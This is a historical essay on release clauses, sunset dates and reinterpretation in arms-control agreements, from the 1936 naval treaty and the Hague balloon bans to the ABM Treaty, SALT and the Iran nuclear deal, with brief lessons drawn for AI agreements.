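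The first recorded use of Article 21 was almost friendly. In 1936 the United States, Britain and Japan relied partly on it to keep old ships they would otherwise have had to dispose of by the end of the year (U.S. State Department, *Retention of naval tonnage by the United States, the United Kingdom*, 1936). When Japan planned to invoke the clause for its submarines, American officials said they appreciated it and, in a statement printed by the State Department, accepted Japan's right to be "the sole judge" of its needs.

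### The 14-inch gun

Britain wanted smaller guns largely to save money. According to Navy General Board, a naval history site, American planners distrusted Japan, so the 1936 treaty let the limit revert to 16 inches if Japan refused the lower one. The planners had good reason to expect a refusal, because Japan had given notice in December 1934 that it would end the Washington treaty and had walked out of the London conference in January 1936.

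British diplomats tried anyway. In January 1937 they planned to tell Tokyo that every other major naval power had agreed to 14 inches, with an exception for two Soviet ships, according to the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)*. Japan first answered that it opposed limits on the quality of ships without limits on their number, as Secretary of State Cordell Hull (1937) reported in *The Secretary of State to the Minister in Switzerland (Wilson)*. This was a real objection, because the 1936 treaty had dropped the caps on total tonnage, and a navy that expects to have fewer ships than its rivals wants each one to be stronger.

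Japan formally refused on 27 March 1937, five days before the deadline, so the gun limit went back to 16 inches, as the treaty provided. In a British parliamentary debate recorded in Hansard (1937), one member told Foreign Secretary Anthony Eden that the treaty's value was now "practically nil", but Eden disagreed.

By then Britain had committed itself to 14-inch guns. Heavy guns and their turrets take years to make, so the Admiralty had ordered them in 1936, well before Japan's answer was due. Britain laid down the battleships *King George V* and *Prince of Wales* on 1 January 1937, the first day after the building pause, and all five ships of the class carried the 14-inch guns. *Naval Gun Limitation* (Wanganui Chronicle, March 1937) reported that Britain thought its new gun good enough to keep whatever Japan decided, though officials could be expected to say so with the guns already on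 order.

The United States could wait to choose a gun size. Its designers had planned *North Carolina* around twelve 14-inch guns in four-gun turrets, but made sure that three-gun turrets with 16-inch guns would fit in the same places. Washington asked Japan once more to accept 14 inches, and the Otago Daily Times' *Gun Calibres* (1937) reported in June that Tokyo would refuse. The navy then switched to nine 16-inch guns before laying the keel in October. In wartime service *North Carolina* could fire about 24,300 pounds of armour-piercing shell in one salvo, against 15,900 for *King George V*. However, the late change left the ship with armour designed to stop 14-inch shells.

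So Britain, which had pressed for the lower limit, ended up with the smaller guns. But a ship with larger guns might have been less useful if it had arrived two years later. Britain was at war from September 1939, and *King George V* was ready in time to help sink the German battleship *Bismarck* in May 1941.

### From 35,000 to 45,000 tons

Japan no longer had to report its new ships once the older treaties ended. In June 1937 the minister responsible for the British navy told Parliament that he had no information about Japanese battleship plans, according to *Naval Armament Programmes*, a report in New Zealand's Papers Past newspaper archive.

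Without firm information, rumours spread about the size of Japan's new battleships. A late 1936 dispatch printed by the U.S. State Department described an opinion among naval attachés in Tokyo that Japan might build one or more battleships as large as 50,000 tons. *Strong Cruisers*, on Papers Past, reported that by February 1938 officials in Washington believed in one or two ships of 43,000 tons, "largely for show purposes". Time magazine put the figure at 46,000 tons.

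On 5 February 1938, Britain, France and the United States told Japan that they would resume their freedom of action unless it gave explicit assurances that the reports were unfounded. Eden called the reports "persistent and cumulative" (Hansard, 1938). A week later, Japan declined to provide the information or the assurances.

In private, the three governments admitted how little they knew. Johnson, an American diplomat, wrote in *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State*, his account of an early March meeting, that the French had not been able to establish that Japan was building such ships. On 8 March, Hull (1938) wrote in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)* that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of a ship over the limits, and that using Article 25 was "open to serious objection".

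Hull would have preferred Article 26, which required only a change of circumstances, but that article released a navy from its building programme and not from the 35,000-ton limit. He gave way on the choice of article and proposed a different justification. In *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, he drafted a statement that Japan's refusal to give information left the signatories no alternative but to accept the reports they had received.

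Japan's silence was weak evidence on its own, because its navy kept its plans secret by policy. Its failure to accept a British offer was stronger evidence, because it would have given up little by accepting if it had nothing to hide. Japan's ambassador in London had asked what assurances would be enough. According to Johnson, the Foreign Office wanted Japan to state that it had not built, was not building and did not currently intend to build ships over the limits. Japan would also have to supply its maximum tonnages and gun calibre, which could remain unpublished, and give warning before changing its plans.

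Japan was already building a battleship in secret. Workers at the Kure naval yard had laid the keel of *Yamato* on 4 November 1937, three months before the Western notes. As built, the ship carried nine 18.1-inch guns and displaced about 64,000 tons, which was more than 80 percent over the old limit and higher than any rumour had suggested. By April 1938 Japan had also started a sister ship, *Musashi*. That month, Japanese naval circles said that Japan would have to build bigger ships if the Americans did, according to Papers Past's *Navy Strength*.

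### Bargaining over the new ceiling

At the end of March the United States and Britain gave notice under Article 25. France said it would not exceed 35,000 tons unless another European power did. The signatories then had three months to agree on how far ships could exceed the limit.

Hull had insisted in March on no upper limit. At a meeting on 12 April, the French warned that this would encourage the navies of continental Europe to build, and the British argued that any reasonable limit, even a high one, was better than none. Ambassador Joseph Kennedy reported both arguments to Washington in *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy) to the Secretary of State*. In early May, Hull agreed to a ceiling of 45,000 tons and to keeping the 16-inch gun limit. He later wrote that British arguments were largely why he had accepted a ceiling at all.

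Britain reportedly preferred 42,000 tons, but Hull replied that the choice was 45,000 tons or "complete freedom" for everyone. The three governments signed a protocol for 45,000 tons on 30 June 1938. Germany signed a similar protocol that day, and Britain expected the Soviet Union to follow. In Hansard (1938), the British navy minister, Duff Cooper, said 45,000 tons was more than Britain had wanted but the lowest limit the three governments could agree on. Britain promised to stay at 40,000 tons for the time being and asked other European navies to do the same.

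The signatories did not invoke Article 6 over cruisers. Reports of oversized Japanese cruisers might have justified a release from the limits, but the Americans thought they could counter those ships with battleships, according to a report in Papers Past.

Britain used its new freedom to plan the *Lion* class at about 40,000 tons. Naval Gazing's *Lion and Vanguard* explains that designers couldn't fit 16-inch guns on a 35,000-ton ship without sacrificing firepower, speed or armour. Shipyards began two *Lion*-class ships in 1939 but never finished them. The United States completed four ships of the 45,000-ton *Iowa* class. The first was laid down in June 1940 and entered service in 1943, more than a year after *Yamato*.

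### Orderly, and too late

The case that the clauses worked rests on what happened among the countries that stayed. No signatory left the treaty, and all of them were still required to report new ships. The United States moved from no limit to a limit of 45,000 tons, and Hull attributed the change to the British. This is good evidence that compulsory consultation mattered, and a simple withdrawal clause would not have required it.

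Japan had signed nothing in 1936, so holding to 35,000 tons would have restrained only the countries that were already complying. The criticism that the limit disappeared as soon as someone threatened it therefore seems only half fair. The more serious failure came earlier, when Japan left the treaty system. Hall (1982), in an Oxford thesis on the naval treaties, dates the end of naval limitation to 1936, before either release. Andrade (1966), in *United States Naval Policy in the Disarmament Era, 1921-1937*, judges that the treaties generally helped American security, but that disarmament succeeds less often the deeper the antagonism between the countries involved. On that view, no wording of Article 25 could have done much to preserve the limit.

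The new ceiling was also weaker than it looked. Hull had derived 45,000 tons from American needs, so it did not constrain the navy most eager to build. Germany was already building *Bismarck* at nearly 42,000 tons while declaring it at 35,000. When war began in September 1939, Article 24 allowed Britain and France to suspend any of the limits.

The release came too late as a military response, but the three months' notice caused only a small part of the delay. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that a notice period should be short enough for signatories to stay ahead of an outsider who starts to catch up, and suggests four months for a treaty on AI. Article 25's notice period was shorter than that. But *Yamato*'s keel had been down for nearly five months before anyone gave notice, and the United States took another two years to begin a 45,000-ton ship.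 A shorter notice period would have saved weeks, while knowing what was being built in the Kure yard could have saved months and might have changed the ceiling as well.

Article 25 required an actual or authorised ship, but the signatories acted on suspicion. Their suspicion in 1938 turned out to be right, but the same procedure would have raised the limit if it had been wrong. A stricter standard of proof would have rewarded Japan for its secrecy, while a looser one would let any navy that wants bigger ships cite a rumour. AI companies' clauses about competitors face the same difficulty.

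The signatories carried out most of these conditions, although individual navies sometimes declined the freedom they had gained.

| Condition | When it came due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington powers confer on technical change after eight years | August 1931 | Apparently lapsed; the 1930 London conference came first |
| A navy may exceed its 1930 quotas if an outsider's building threatens it | 1936 | Carried out, to keep old ships |
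| The 14-inch gun limit reverts to 16 inches if a Washington power refuses it | April 1937 | Carried out; Britain waived the larger gun for the *King George V* class |
| Signatories may build larger cruisers if another country's cruisers threaten them | February 1938, if the reports were true | Waived |
| Signatories may exceed 35,000 tons if an outsider does | March to June 1938 | Carried out by the United States and Britain, on suspicion; waived by France |

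## Did limits written for future weapons hold once the weapons could be built?

The naval treaties limited ships that every signatory already knew how to build. Three other agreements covered weapons that were still crude or did not yet exist: bombs dropped from the air, missile defences using lasers or other new physics, and lasers that blind people. Most of the great powers abandoned the ban on aerial bombing once airships became useful. The limits on missile defence lasted thirty years and ended because of defences that used ordinary rockets. The ban on blinding lasers has held, but militaries may never have wanted them much.

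### Balloons

In 1899, at the first Hague Peace Conference, Russia proposed a ban on dropping projectiles or explosives from balloons. According to William Hull's *The Two Hague Conferences and Their Contributions to International Law* (1908), a subcommission voted almost unanimously to make the ban permanent.

A week later an American delegate, Captain Crozier, proposed a five-year ban instead. The balloons of 1899 could not be steered and carried little, so their bombs would fall at random on soldiers and civilians. Crozier was willing to ban such bombing, but he argued that a better aircraft might one day strike the decisive point of a battle, ending the fighting sooner and sparing everyone elsewhere. Since nobody had any experience of such a weapon, he said, the conference should "confine our action within the limits of our knowledge". A Russian delegate held out for a ten-year ban but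 failed, and the conference unanimously adopted the five-year ban.

Crozier's reasoning implied a trigger based on accuracy, with bombing allowed once aircraft could hit their targets. The delegates chose a date instead, which required no measurement and let them reconsider when they knew more.

The ICRC's text of *Declaration (IV,1)* covers balloons and "other new methods of a similar nature", so the ban could apply to aircraft that nobody had yet built. It applied only to wars between its parties, and lapsed if a non-party joined the fighting. France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives*, which gives its end as 4 September 1905. (William Hull counts the five years from the signing and gives July 1904.) By the Dutch date, Russia and Japan were at war for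 the last year and a half of the ban. Neither seems to have bombed the other from the air, but neither had an aircraft that could have done it usefully.

By the time the second conference met in 1907, airships could be steered. That summer the French prime minister and war minister spent two hours flying around Paris in one. Belgium proposed another five-year ban, and Britain proposed a ban lasting until the end of a third peace conference. The British version passed by 29 votes to 8, with 7 abstentions. Russia, which had proposed the original ban, voted against renewing it, as did France and Germany. Japan abstained, saying it saw little use in binding itself while the great military powers disagreed.

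Only Britain and the United States among the great powers ratified the new declaration, according to an introductory note in lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (XIV) on Explosives from Balloons, 1907*. The third conference never met, so the declaration is formally still in force among its parties. The first ban had expired just as the weapon was becoming worth having, which let every government decide again whether to be bound, and most of those likely to use the weapon decided against it.

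An Italian officer, Giulio Gavotti, carried out the first bombing from an aeroplane on 1 November 1911, during Italy's war with the Ottoman Empire in Libya (Smithsonian Magazine's *The World's First Warplane*). The Ottoman government protested under the 1907 declaration, and Italy replied that it covered balloons and not heavier-than-air machines, according to *112 years since the first bomb dropping from an aircraft*, on the aviation site Afterburner. The reply was weak, because the declaration also mentioned similar methods, but Italy didn't need a better one because it had never signed the declaration. The Ottoman Empire had signed but never ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's entry for 1907. *The Use of Balloons in the War Between Italy and Turkey* (1912), a comment in the American Journal of International Law, concluded that the declaration bound neither side.

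No court or commission was responsible for interpreting the declaration, so each government interpreted it for itself. In 1923 a member of Parliament asked why Britain was not acting on the ban. The air minister, Samuel Hoare, answered that the declaration applied only to wars in which every belligerent was a party to it, and that very few powers had ratified it (Hansard, 1923). Ethiopia joined the declaration in August 1935. Two months later Italy, which had not joined, invaded and bombed Ethiopia.

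The 1907 conference also extended an older rule against bombarding undefended towns to cover attack "by whatever means". This rule depended on the target rather than the aircraft, so better technology could not make it obsolete in the same way. But Lamberth and Scharre point out in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that its drafters did not foresee how weak air defences would be, so the word "undefended" meant little.

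### "Other physical principles"

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system is designed to destroy long-range missiles in flight. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to forgo nearly all such defences, because each would have built more missiles to overwhelm the other's. Their Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each country two sites with 100 interceptors apiece, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. The treaty also banned developing, testing or deploying systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers.

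The negotiators knew that something other than a rocket might one day stop a missile, and dealt with this in Agreed Statement D, printed in the Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972). If systems "based on other physical principles" appeared, such as a laser that could replace an interceptor missile, the two governments would first discuss specific limits in the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body. They would then have to agree on those limits under the treaty's procedure for amendments. Until they did, neither could deploy the new system. This reversed the arrangement made at The Hague in 1899, where the ban ended unless governments agreed to renew it. (New START, signed in 2010, has a looser provision under which either side may raise new kinds of offensive arms for discussion.)

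In 1983 President Reagan started the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme that included lasers and other weapons in space. In October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the ABM Treaty allowed the development and testing of systems based on new physics. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, supported this position by citing Article II, which describes an ABM system as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. He argued that this definition covered only the technology of 1972. On this broad reading, the ban on developing and testing space-based systems did not apply to lasers, and Statement D restricted only their deployment.

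The best argument for the broad reading is that Statement D, a separate provision for future systems, would seem redundant if the treaty already covered them. The Heritage Foundation's *Weighing the Evidence* called the text "at best ambiguous" and argued that it clearly treated advanced technologies differently from traditional ones. The dispute also had practical consequences, because under the narrow reading engineers could not test space-based interceptors under real conditions in space.

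But Statement D also has a function under the narrow reading. On that reading, a country may develop and test a laser at a fixed site on land but may not deploy it without the other country's agreement, and it may not even develop a laser based in space. The statement opens by giving its purpose as securing "the obligation not to deploy ABM systems" beyond those the treaty permits, which makes sense only if that obligation already applied to future systems. The word "currently" also suggests that the list of parts illustrated what such a system contained in 1972. Gerard Smith, who had led the American delegation, rejected the new reading.

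Within days of McFarlane's announcement, Secretary of State George Shultz said that the broad reading was legally justified but that the programme would keep to the narrow one. This left the limit in place as a policy that the administration could change when it liked.

Congress objected partly to protect its own powers. The Senate had approved the ABM Treaty in 1972 on the basis of officials' explanations, and its consent would mean little if a later president could substitute another meaning. Sam Nunn, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, studied the record and told the Senate in March 1987 that the record did not support the broad reading. Later that year Congress barred spending on tests that only the broad reading would have allowed. In 1988 the Senate approved a treaty on intermediate-range missiles on condition that presidents interpret it as the president and the Senate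 had understood it at the time of approval. The Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading of the ABM Treaty in July 1993.

A government can erode a limit by reinterpreting it, without amending the treaty, waiting out a notice period or telling the other side. The Reagan administration's 1985 reinterpretation of the ABM Treaty failed because the tests needed money that only Congress could provide. The Soviet government could protest but could not impose its own reading. The joint commission could settle such questions, and in 1978 the two governments had used an agreed statement to define when a test counted as an ABM test. The administration announced its new reading without going to the commission first.

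### Five years for wider limits

Two weeks before the ABM Treaty was signed in 1972, Smith made a nonbinding statement about when the United States might withdraw. If the two countries did not agree on more complete limits on offensive weapons within five years, he said, American "supreme interests could be jeopardized", and this would be "a basis for withdrawal". The treaty allowed a party to leave on those grounds. Finke surveyed the ABM Treaty and other major agreements and found none that specifies criteria for ending the whole treaty. Smith's statement was a unilateral attempt to supply such a criterion.

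The five years ended in 1977 without an agreement. The two governments did not sign the next treaty on offensive weapons, SALT II, until June 1979, and the United States never ratified it. Yet the United States stayed in the ABM Treaty, and in a joint review in November 1977 both governments said the treaty was working well.

Smith's statement gave the United States a reason to leave the treaty but did not require it to. By 1977 leaving would have gained it little, because it had shut down its only missile defence site the year before. Withdrawal would have freed the Soviet Union to expand its defences while the United States had none to expand. The Hatfield-Exon-Mitchell law on nuclear testing similarly gave the United States a freedom it had no immediate use for.

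### Three and five kilometres per second

During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired short-range Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, and American interest in "theatre" defences against such missiles grew. The ABM Treaty did not limit these defences, but it forbade giving them the ability to stop strategic missiles, and it never defined a strategic missile. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* traces the problem to the missiles the United States and the Soviet Union had in 1972. They had treated a Soviet submarine-launched missile as strategic, though its range was only 1,400 kilometres. By the 1990s China had a theatre missile with a range of 3,500 kilometres, so a defence against it could fall under the treaty's limits by the old standard.

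The United States proposed that the treaty cover a defence only if it had demonstrated that it could destroy a target moving faster than 5 kilometres per second. The Chinese missile reportedly peaked at about that speed, and modern strategic missiles reached at least 7. Russia wanted the target threshold set at 3 kilometres per second and interceptors capped at the same speed. It also objected to relying on demonstrations, because a system might be able to stop Russian missiles without ever having been tested against one.

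Under the agreements of September 1997, a theatre defence automatically complied with the ABM Treaty if its interceptors flew no faster than 3 kilometres per second and its test targets flew no faster than 5 kilometres per second and no farther than 3,500 kilometres. The parties had to keep to the same target limits when testing faster interceptors and could not base them in space, but each country would judge for itself whether its faster systems complied.

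The United States had set the thresholds with its own plans in mind. Five of its six main theatre programmes fell under the automatic rule, including the Army's THAAD, whose interceptor reportedly reached about 2.8 kilometres per second. American officials had already cleared the sixth, a faster Navy system, in their own review. Russia got annual exchanges of information and a promise of further consultation. Some Russian observers argued that this promise required both countries to agree before the United States deployed a fast system, but the Clinton administration denied that Russia had a veto. The thresholds were clear, but the two countries still had not settled who would decide on the fastest interceptors, which worried Russia most.

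The agreements never took effect, even though both sides had found quantities they could define and measure. The Clinton administration at first called them clarifications that did not need the Senate's approval. It later prepared to argue that Congress had already approved the main figures, 5 kilometres per second and 3,500 kilometres, because a defence law for 1996 contained them. In March 1997 it gave way and promised to submit the agreements, but only after the Russian parliament approved START II, a treaty cutting long-range weapons. The parliament did so in April 2000, on the condition that the United States ratify the 1997 agreements before START II took effect. Clinton never sent them to the Senate, where many Republicans wanted to get rid of the ABM Treaty altogether.

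### The withdrawal of 2001

On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. He said the treaty dated from a different world and hindered defence against terrorists and hostile states with a few missiles. Thirteen Republican senators had made much the same argument in 1995, writing that American security should not rest on a "Cold War-era treaty".

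Defenders of the treaty replied that it still had a purpose after the Soviet Union collapsed. Russia and the United States still aimed thousands of warheads at each other, and Russian officials had said they would stop cutting theirs if the United States built a nationwide defence. President Putin called the withdrawal a mistake, though he said it did not threaten Russia's security.

Each side was partly right. North Korea's missiles were a danger that the 1972 negotiators had not considered, and the treaty's ban on nationwide defence was an obstacle to defending against them. That was a reason to amend the treaty, but it didn't show that the balance with Russia no longer needed one. The most pessimistic prediction proved wrong at first. Russia renounced START II the day after the US withdrawal took effect in June 2002, but it had just signed a new treaty to reduce deployed warheads. In 2018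 Putin presented a set of new long-range nuclear weapons as Russia's answer to the withdrawal, which better fits the argument of the treaty's defenders.

Weapons based on new physics played little part in the end of the ABM Treaty. The interceptors that the United States began installing in Alaska in 2004 were rockets in silos, much like those the treaty had listed in 1972, but with better guidance. No laser came close enough to deployment to require the discussions promised in Statement D. Congress had blocked the reinterpretation of the treaty but could not prevent Bush from withdrawing without its consent. Members of the House sued over the lack of consent, and a federal court dismissed the case.

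### Lasers that blind

In October 1995 a conference in Vienna adopted a protocol banning laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. Lamberth and Scharre note that it restricts a laser's intended use, not technical characteristics such as power. The protocol sets a numerical threshold for the injury, defining permanent blindness as irreversible loss of sight, to worse than 20/200 in both eyes together. More powerful lasers therefore don't make the rule out of date. By contrast, the 1899 ban on poison gas covered only gas delivered by projectiles. In 1915 Germany released chlorine from canisters at Ypres, which the ban's wording technically allowed.

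CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), by the same two authors, says the laser ban has worked "remarkably well to date". It partly credits the ban's narrow wording, which lets armies use "dazzlers" that blind people temporarily. Dazzlers have much the same effect on the battlefield, so armies lost little by giving up lasers that blind permanently.

There was some demand for blinding lasers. The Pentagon cancelled a rifle-mounted laser in the month the protocol was adopted, and a Chinese company had been showing a laser meant to damage eyesight at arms fairs. But neither country relied on such weapons yet, and a weapon is easier to ban before an army has built its plans around it.

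If armies had badly wanted to blind people, the protocol's wording would probably not have stopped them. It permits blindness as a side effect of a laser's legitimate military use, so a government could describe a blinding weapon as a rangefinder or a device for disabling sensors. The protocol has no inspectors, and each government judges the purpose of its own weapons, in some countries through a formal legal review. There is little sign that governments have exploited this loophole, which suggests that the ban held mainly because demand for blinding weapons was weak. The wording also helped because it did not restrict the more useful lasers. A rule about intended use would be much harder to maintain if the forbidden use were the valuable one.

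The laser protocol contains no condition that could be triggered, so none of the outcome labels applies to it. The outcomes for the other agreements' conditions are as follows.

| Condition | When it came due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The 1899 ban on bombing from the air ends after five years | September 1905 | Lapsed; most great powers rejected the 1907 renewal |
| The 1907 ban lasts until a third peace conference ends | The conference never met | Untested |
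| The United States may leave the ABM Treaty if wider arms limits take more than five years | 1977 | Waived |
| Missile defences based on new physics require discussion and agreement | None was ready to deploy before the treaty ended | Untested; Congress blocked the 1985 reinterpretation |
| Theatre defences escape the treaty's limits if they meet the 1997 speed and range thresholds | Never took effect | Untested |
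| A party may leave the ABM Treaty if extraordinary events jeopardise its supreme interests | December 2001, in the American government's judgment | Carried out |

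## What happened when time limits ran out?

The 1899 ban on bombing from balloons ended on the date set by its drafters. Later nuclear agreements also had end dates, but these were a poor guide to how long countries would follow the limits. The United States followed a 1972 agreement for more than eight years after it expired. Iran exceeded the main caps in its 2015 nuclear deal more than eleven years before they were due to end.

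### Why governments choose an end date

An end date lets governments accept limits for a few years that they would refuse permanently. This is useful when nobody knows what weapons will look like in a decade. An end date can also put pressure on both sides to negotiate, since they lose the old limits unless they agree on new ones.

The *Interim Agreement* (1972), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed on the same day as the ABM Treaty, froze the number of launchers for long-range ballistic missiles for five years. It left the United States with 1,054 launchers on land and the Soviet Union with an estimated 1,618, counting those under construction. Congress made clear that year that it wanted equal numbers in any permanent treaty. But the United States wasn't building more launchers on land, so a five-year freeze slowed the Soviet build-up with little effect on American plans.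 The two countries also agreed that its terms would not prejudice those of a later agreement.

Fixed time limits are easy to check, but Finke points out two weaknesses. Those who expect a limit to lapse can use the time before it does to prepare for what comes after, and anyone who wants to influence the renewal can organise around the known date. Both problems appeared in the nuclear cases.

### The freeze that outlived its date

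The Interim Agreement expired on 3 October 1977, before a replacement was ready. Each government had announced shortly beforehand that it would keep to the terms while talks continued. A month later, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance told senators that the two sides had "the outlines of a new agreement in sight", according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefings on SALT Negotiations* (1978).

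The freeze restrained the Soviet Union more than the United States. The Soviet navy was still building missile submarines, and once it had 740 launchers on modern ones, it could add more only by dismantling older launchers, up to a total of 950. *The Cruise Missile and Arms Control* (Huisken, 1980) recounts that the navy passed 740 in 1975 and that a short dispute followed because the dismantling lagged behind. The Soviet delegation had also claimed a right to add submarines if America's NATO allies did. This right would have been a release clause, but the United States refused to recognise it.

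The new treaty, SALT II, was not signed until June 1979. The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* allowed each side 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 from 1981, and was to end on 31 December 1985. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the Senate never voted on the treaty, and it never took effect. Presidents Carter and Reagan nevertheless promised to comply as long as the Soviet Union did, and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev made a similar statement, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. The two governments had also promised to follow the earlier agreement, which had expired.

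People disagreed about whether the Soviet Union kept to SALT II. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says both states honoured it until 1986, but the Heritage Foundation's *A Strategy for U.S. SALT II Compliance* put the Soviet Union at least 250 launchers over the 2,250 ceiling. According to Time's *Starting the campaign for a new U.S.-Soviet arms pact*, Moscow would have had to dismantle roughly that many to reach the ceiling in the first place. The informal promises therefore seem to have held back a build-up without producing the cut that a ratified treaty would have required.

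Reagan ended the policy on 27 May 1986, five months after SALT II would have expired. In his statement (Reagan Library, 1986), he accused the Soviet Union of deploying a second new type of land-based missile, which SALT II forbade, and of encrypting its missile test data. That November, the United States deployed its 131st B-52 bomber equipped with cruise missiles and exceeded SALT II's combined sublimit of 1,320 for such bombers and missiles carrying several separately aimed warheads. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Breaks SALT II Limit, Deploys 131st Nuclear B-52* reported that the United States had until then made room for new bombers by dismantling old Poseidon submarines.

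This restraint had required little sacrifice. Two Poseidon submarines due for retirement in 1986 had spent reactor cores, and Reagan did not think the submarines worth refuelling. Going over the limit was not urgent either. National security adviser John Poindexter wrote in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* (1986) that delaying the 131st bomber until late in the year would carry "no significant military penalties". The Federation of American Scientists had argued in 1984 that the Soviet Union was better placed than the United States to build up its forces if the limits disappeared.

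Reagan's later *National Security Decision Directive 260*, published by the State Department, gives Soviet noncompliance as the main reason the United States dropped the limits. Their cost does not explain the decision. Reagan had called SALT II "fatally flawed" long before, so he may not have needed much persuading. In place of the old limits, he promised that if the threat did not change significantly, the United States would not deploy more delivery vehicles or ballistic missile warheads than the Soviet Union, which meant the American limit would rise whenever the Soviet arsenal did.

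### Cruise missiles until the end of 1981

The SALT II negotiators put some of their hardest disputes into a separate protocol that ended much earlier than the treaty. Through 31 December 1981, the State Department's *Protocol to the Treaty Between the United States and the Soviet Union* (1979) barred both sides from deploying ground- or sea-launched cruise missiles (which fly like small pilotless aircraft) with a range of more than 600 kilometres. It also banned the deployment and flight-testing of mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles and of ballistic missiles launched from aircraft.

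The record largely supports the criticism that the cruise missile limit applied only while nobody could have deployed the missiles anyway. According to Huisken, American and Soviet negotiators agreed in September 1977 that the 600-kilometre limit would cover only deployment, so engineers could still develop and test missiles with longer ranges. The signed text banned long-range tests only for cruise missiles with several separately aimed warheads. American ground- and sea-launched missiles were still in development in 1980. The first ground-launched missiles reached Britain in November 1983, almost two years after the limit was due to end, and the nuclear sea-launched version followed in 1984.

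The air-launched version was closer to entering service. The 1977 terms had capped its range at 2,500 kilometres, but the signed protocol omitted that cap.

The short duration made agreement possible. In 1977 the Soviet Union wanted the cruise missile limits in the main treaty, which ran to 1985. NATO governments had come to see the ground-launched cruise missile as an answer to the Soviet SS-20, a new mobile missile aimed at Europe. A limit lasting until 1985 would have blocked its deployment, but one ending in 1981 did not. The Heritage Foundation's *European Reactions to SALT II* reported that Europeans still could not understand why Washington had accepted the 600-kilometre range limit so readily.

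It is unclear whether the Americans outmanoeuvred the Soviet Union here. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks of May 1977 records Vance accepting a "proposed Soviet Protocol", but a Ford administration draft in the Ford Library's *Joint Draft Text Modifications Required to Codify Agreed Provisions* had already moved unresolved issues into a protocol. The Soviet government presumably hoped that the next treaty would renew the limit. No such treaty was concluded in time, and the protocol never took legal effect because it was part of SALT II, which never entered into force.

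### The Iran deal

Less than 1 percent of natural uranium is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share, usually to between 3 and 5 percent for power stations and about 90 percent for bombs. In July 2015 Iran reached a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its enrichment in exchange for relief from sanctions. It agreed to enrich to no more than 3.67 percent, to keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium (measured as uranium hexafluoride, the gas used in enrichment), and to enrich with no more than 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type.

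Iran wanted the world to eventually treat its nuclear programme like any other country's, while the other governments wanted limits to last as long as possible. They compromised on a series of end dates.

| Date | What was due to end |
|---|---|
| October 2020 | The UN embargo on conventional arms |
| October 2023 | UN restrictions on missiles, and most remaining European nuclear sanctions |
| October 2025 | The Security Council resolution behind the deal, including the power to restore UN sanctions |
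| January 2026 | The cap of 5,060 centrifuges |
| January 2031 | The 3.67 percent and 300-kilogram caps, and the ban on enriching at the underground Fordow site |
| 2036 and 2041 | Extra monitoring of centrifuge parts and of uranium ore concentrate |

The first two dates could have come early if the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, had reached a "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in Iran was in peaceful use. Meeting this verification condition would only have sped up sanctions relief, and the caps on enrichment would have stayed in place until their own dates. The IAEA never reached that conclusion.

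The deal also had a "snapback" procedure for restoring UN sanctions. Any participant could tell the Security Council that Iran was seriously failing to keep its commitments. The sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. This prevented Russia and China from using their vetoes to block the return of sanctions, which the Council's normal procedure would have allowed.

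President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal on 8 May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the caps. In July 2019 Iran exceeded the 300-kilogram cap and then the 3.67 percent cap. It resumed enrichment at Fordow that November and stopped observing the limit on centrifuges in January 2020. In 2021 it enriched first to 20 percent and then to 60 percent. To justify this legally, Iran cited a paragraph of the deal that recorded its position that renewed sanctions would be grounds to stop complying "in whole or in part". The European governments disputed that Iran had used this paragraph properly.

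The United States tried to invoke snapback in 2020, but most of the Security Council held that it had lost the right to do so by leaving the deal. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites. Britain, France and Germany invoked snapback on 28 August, and the UN sanctions returned a month later. Iran, Russia and China say the invocation had no legal effect.

By November 2026 inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss inspections while under threat of attack. The agency's last estimate of Iran's uranium enriched to 60 percent, 440.9 kilograms, dates from 13 June 2025, and the agency cannot establish how much there is now or where it is (EconoTimes, *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile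 Remains Unverified*, 2026). Nor does the agency know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared the day before the bombing began, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany demanded that Iran restore access (Israel National News, *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*, 2026). Iran has raised the prospect of enriching to 90 percent, as Stephen N R reports in *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*.

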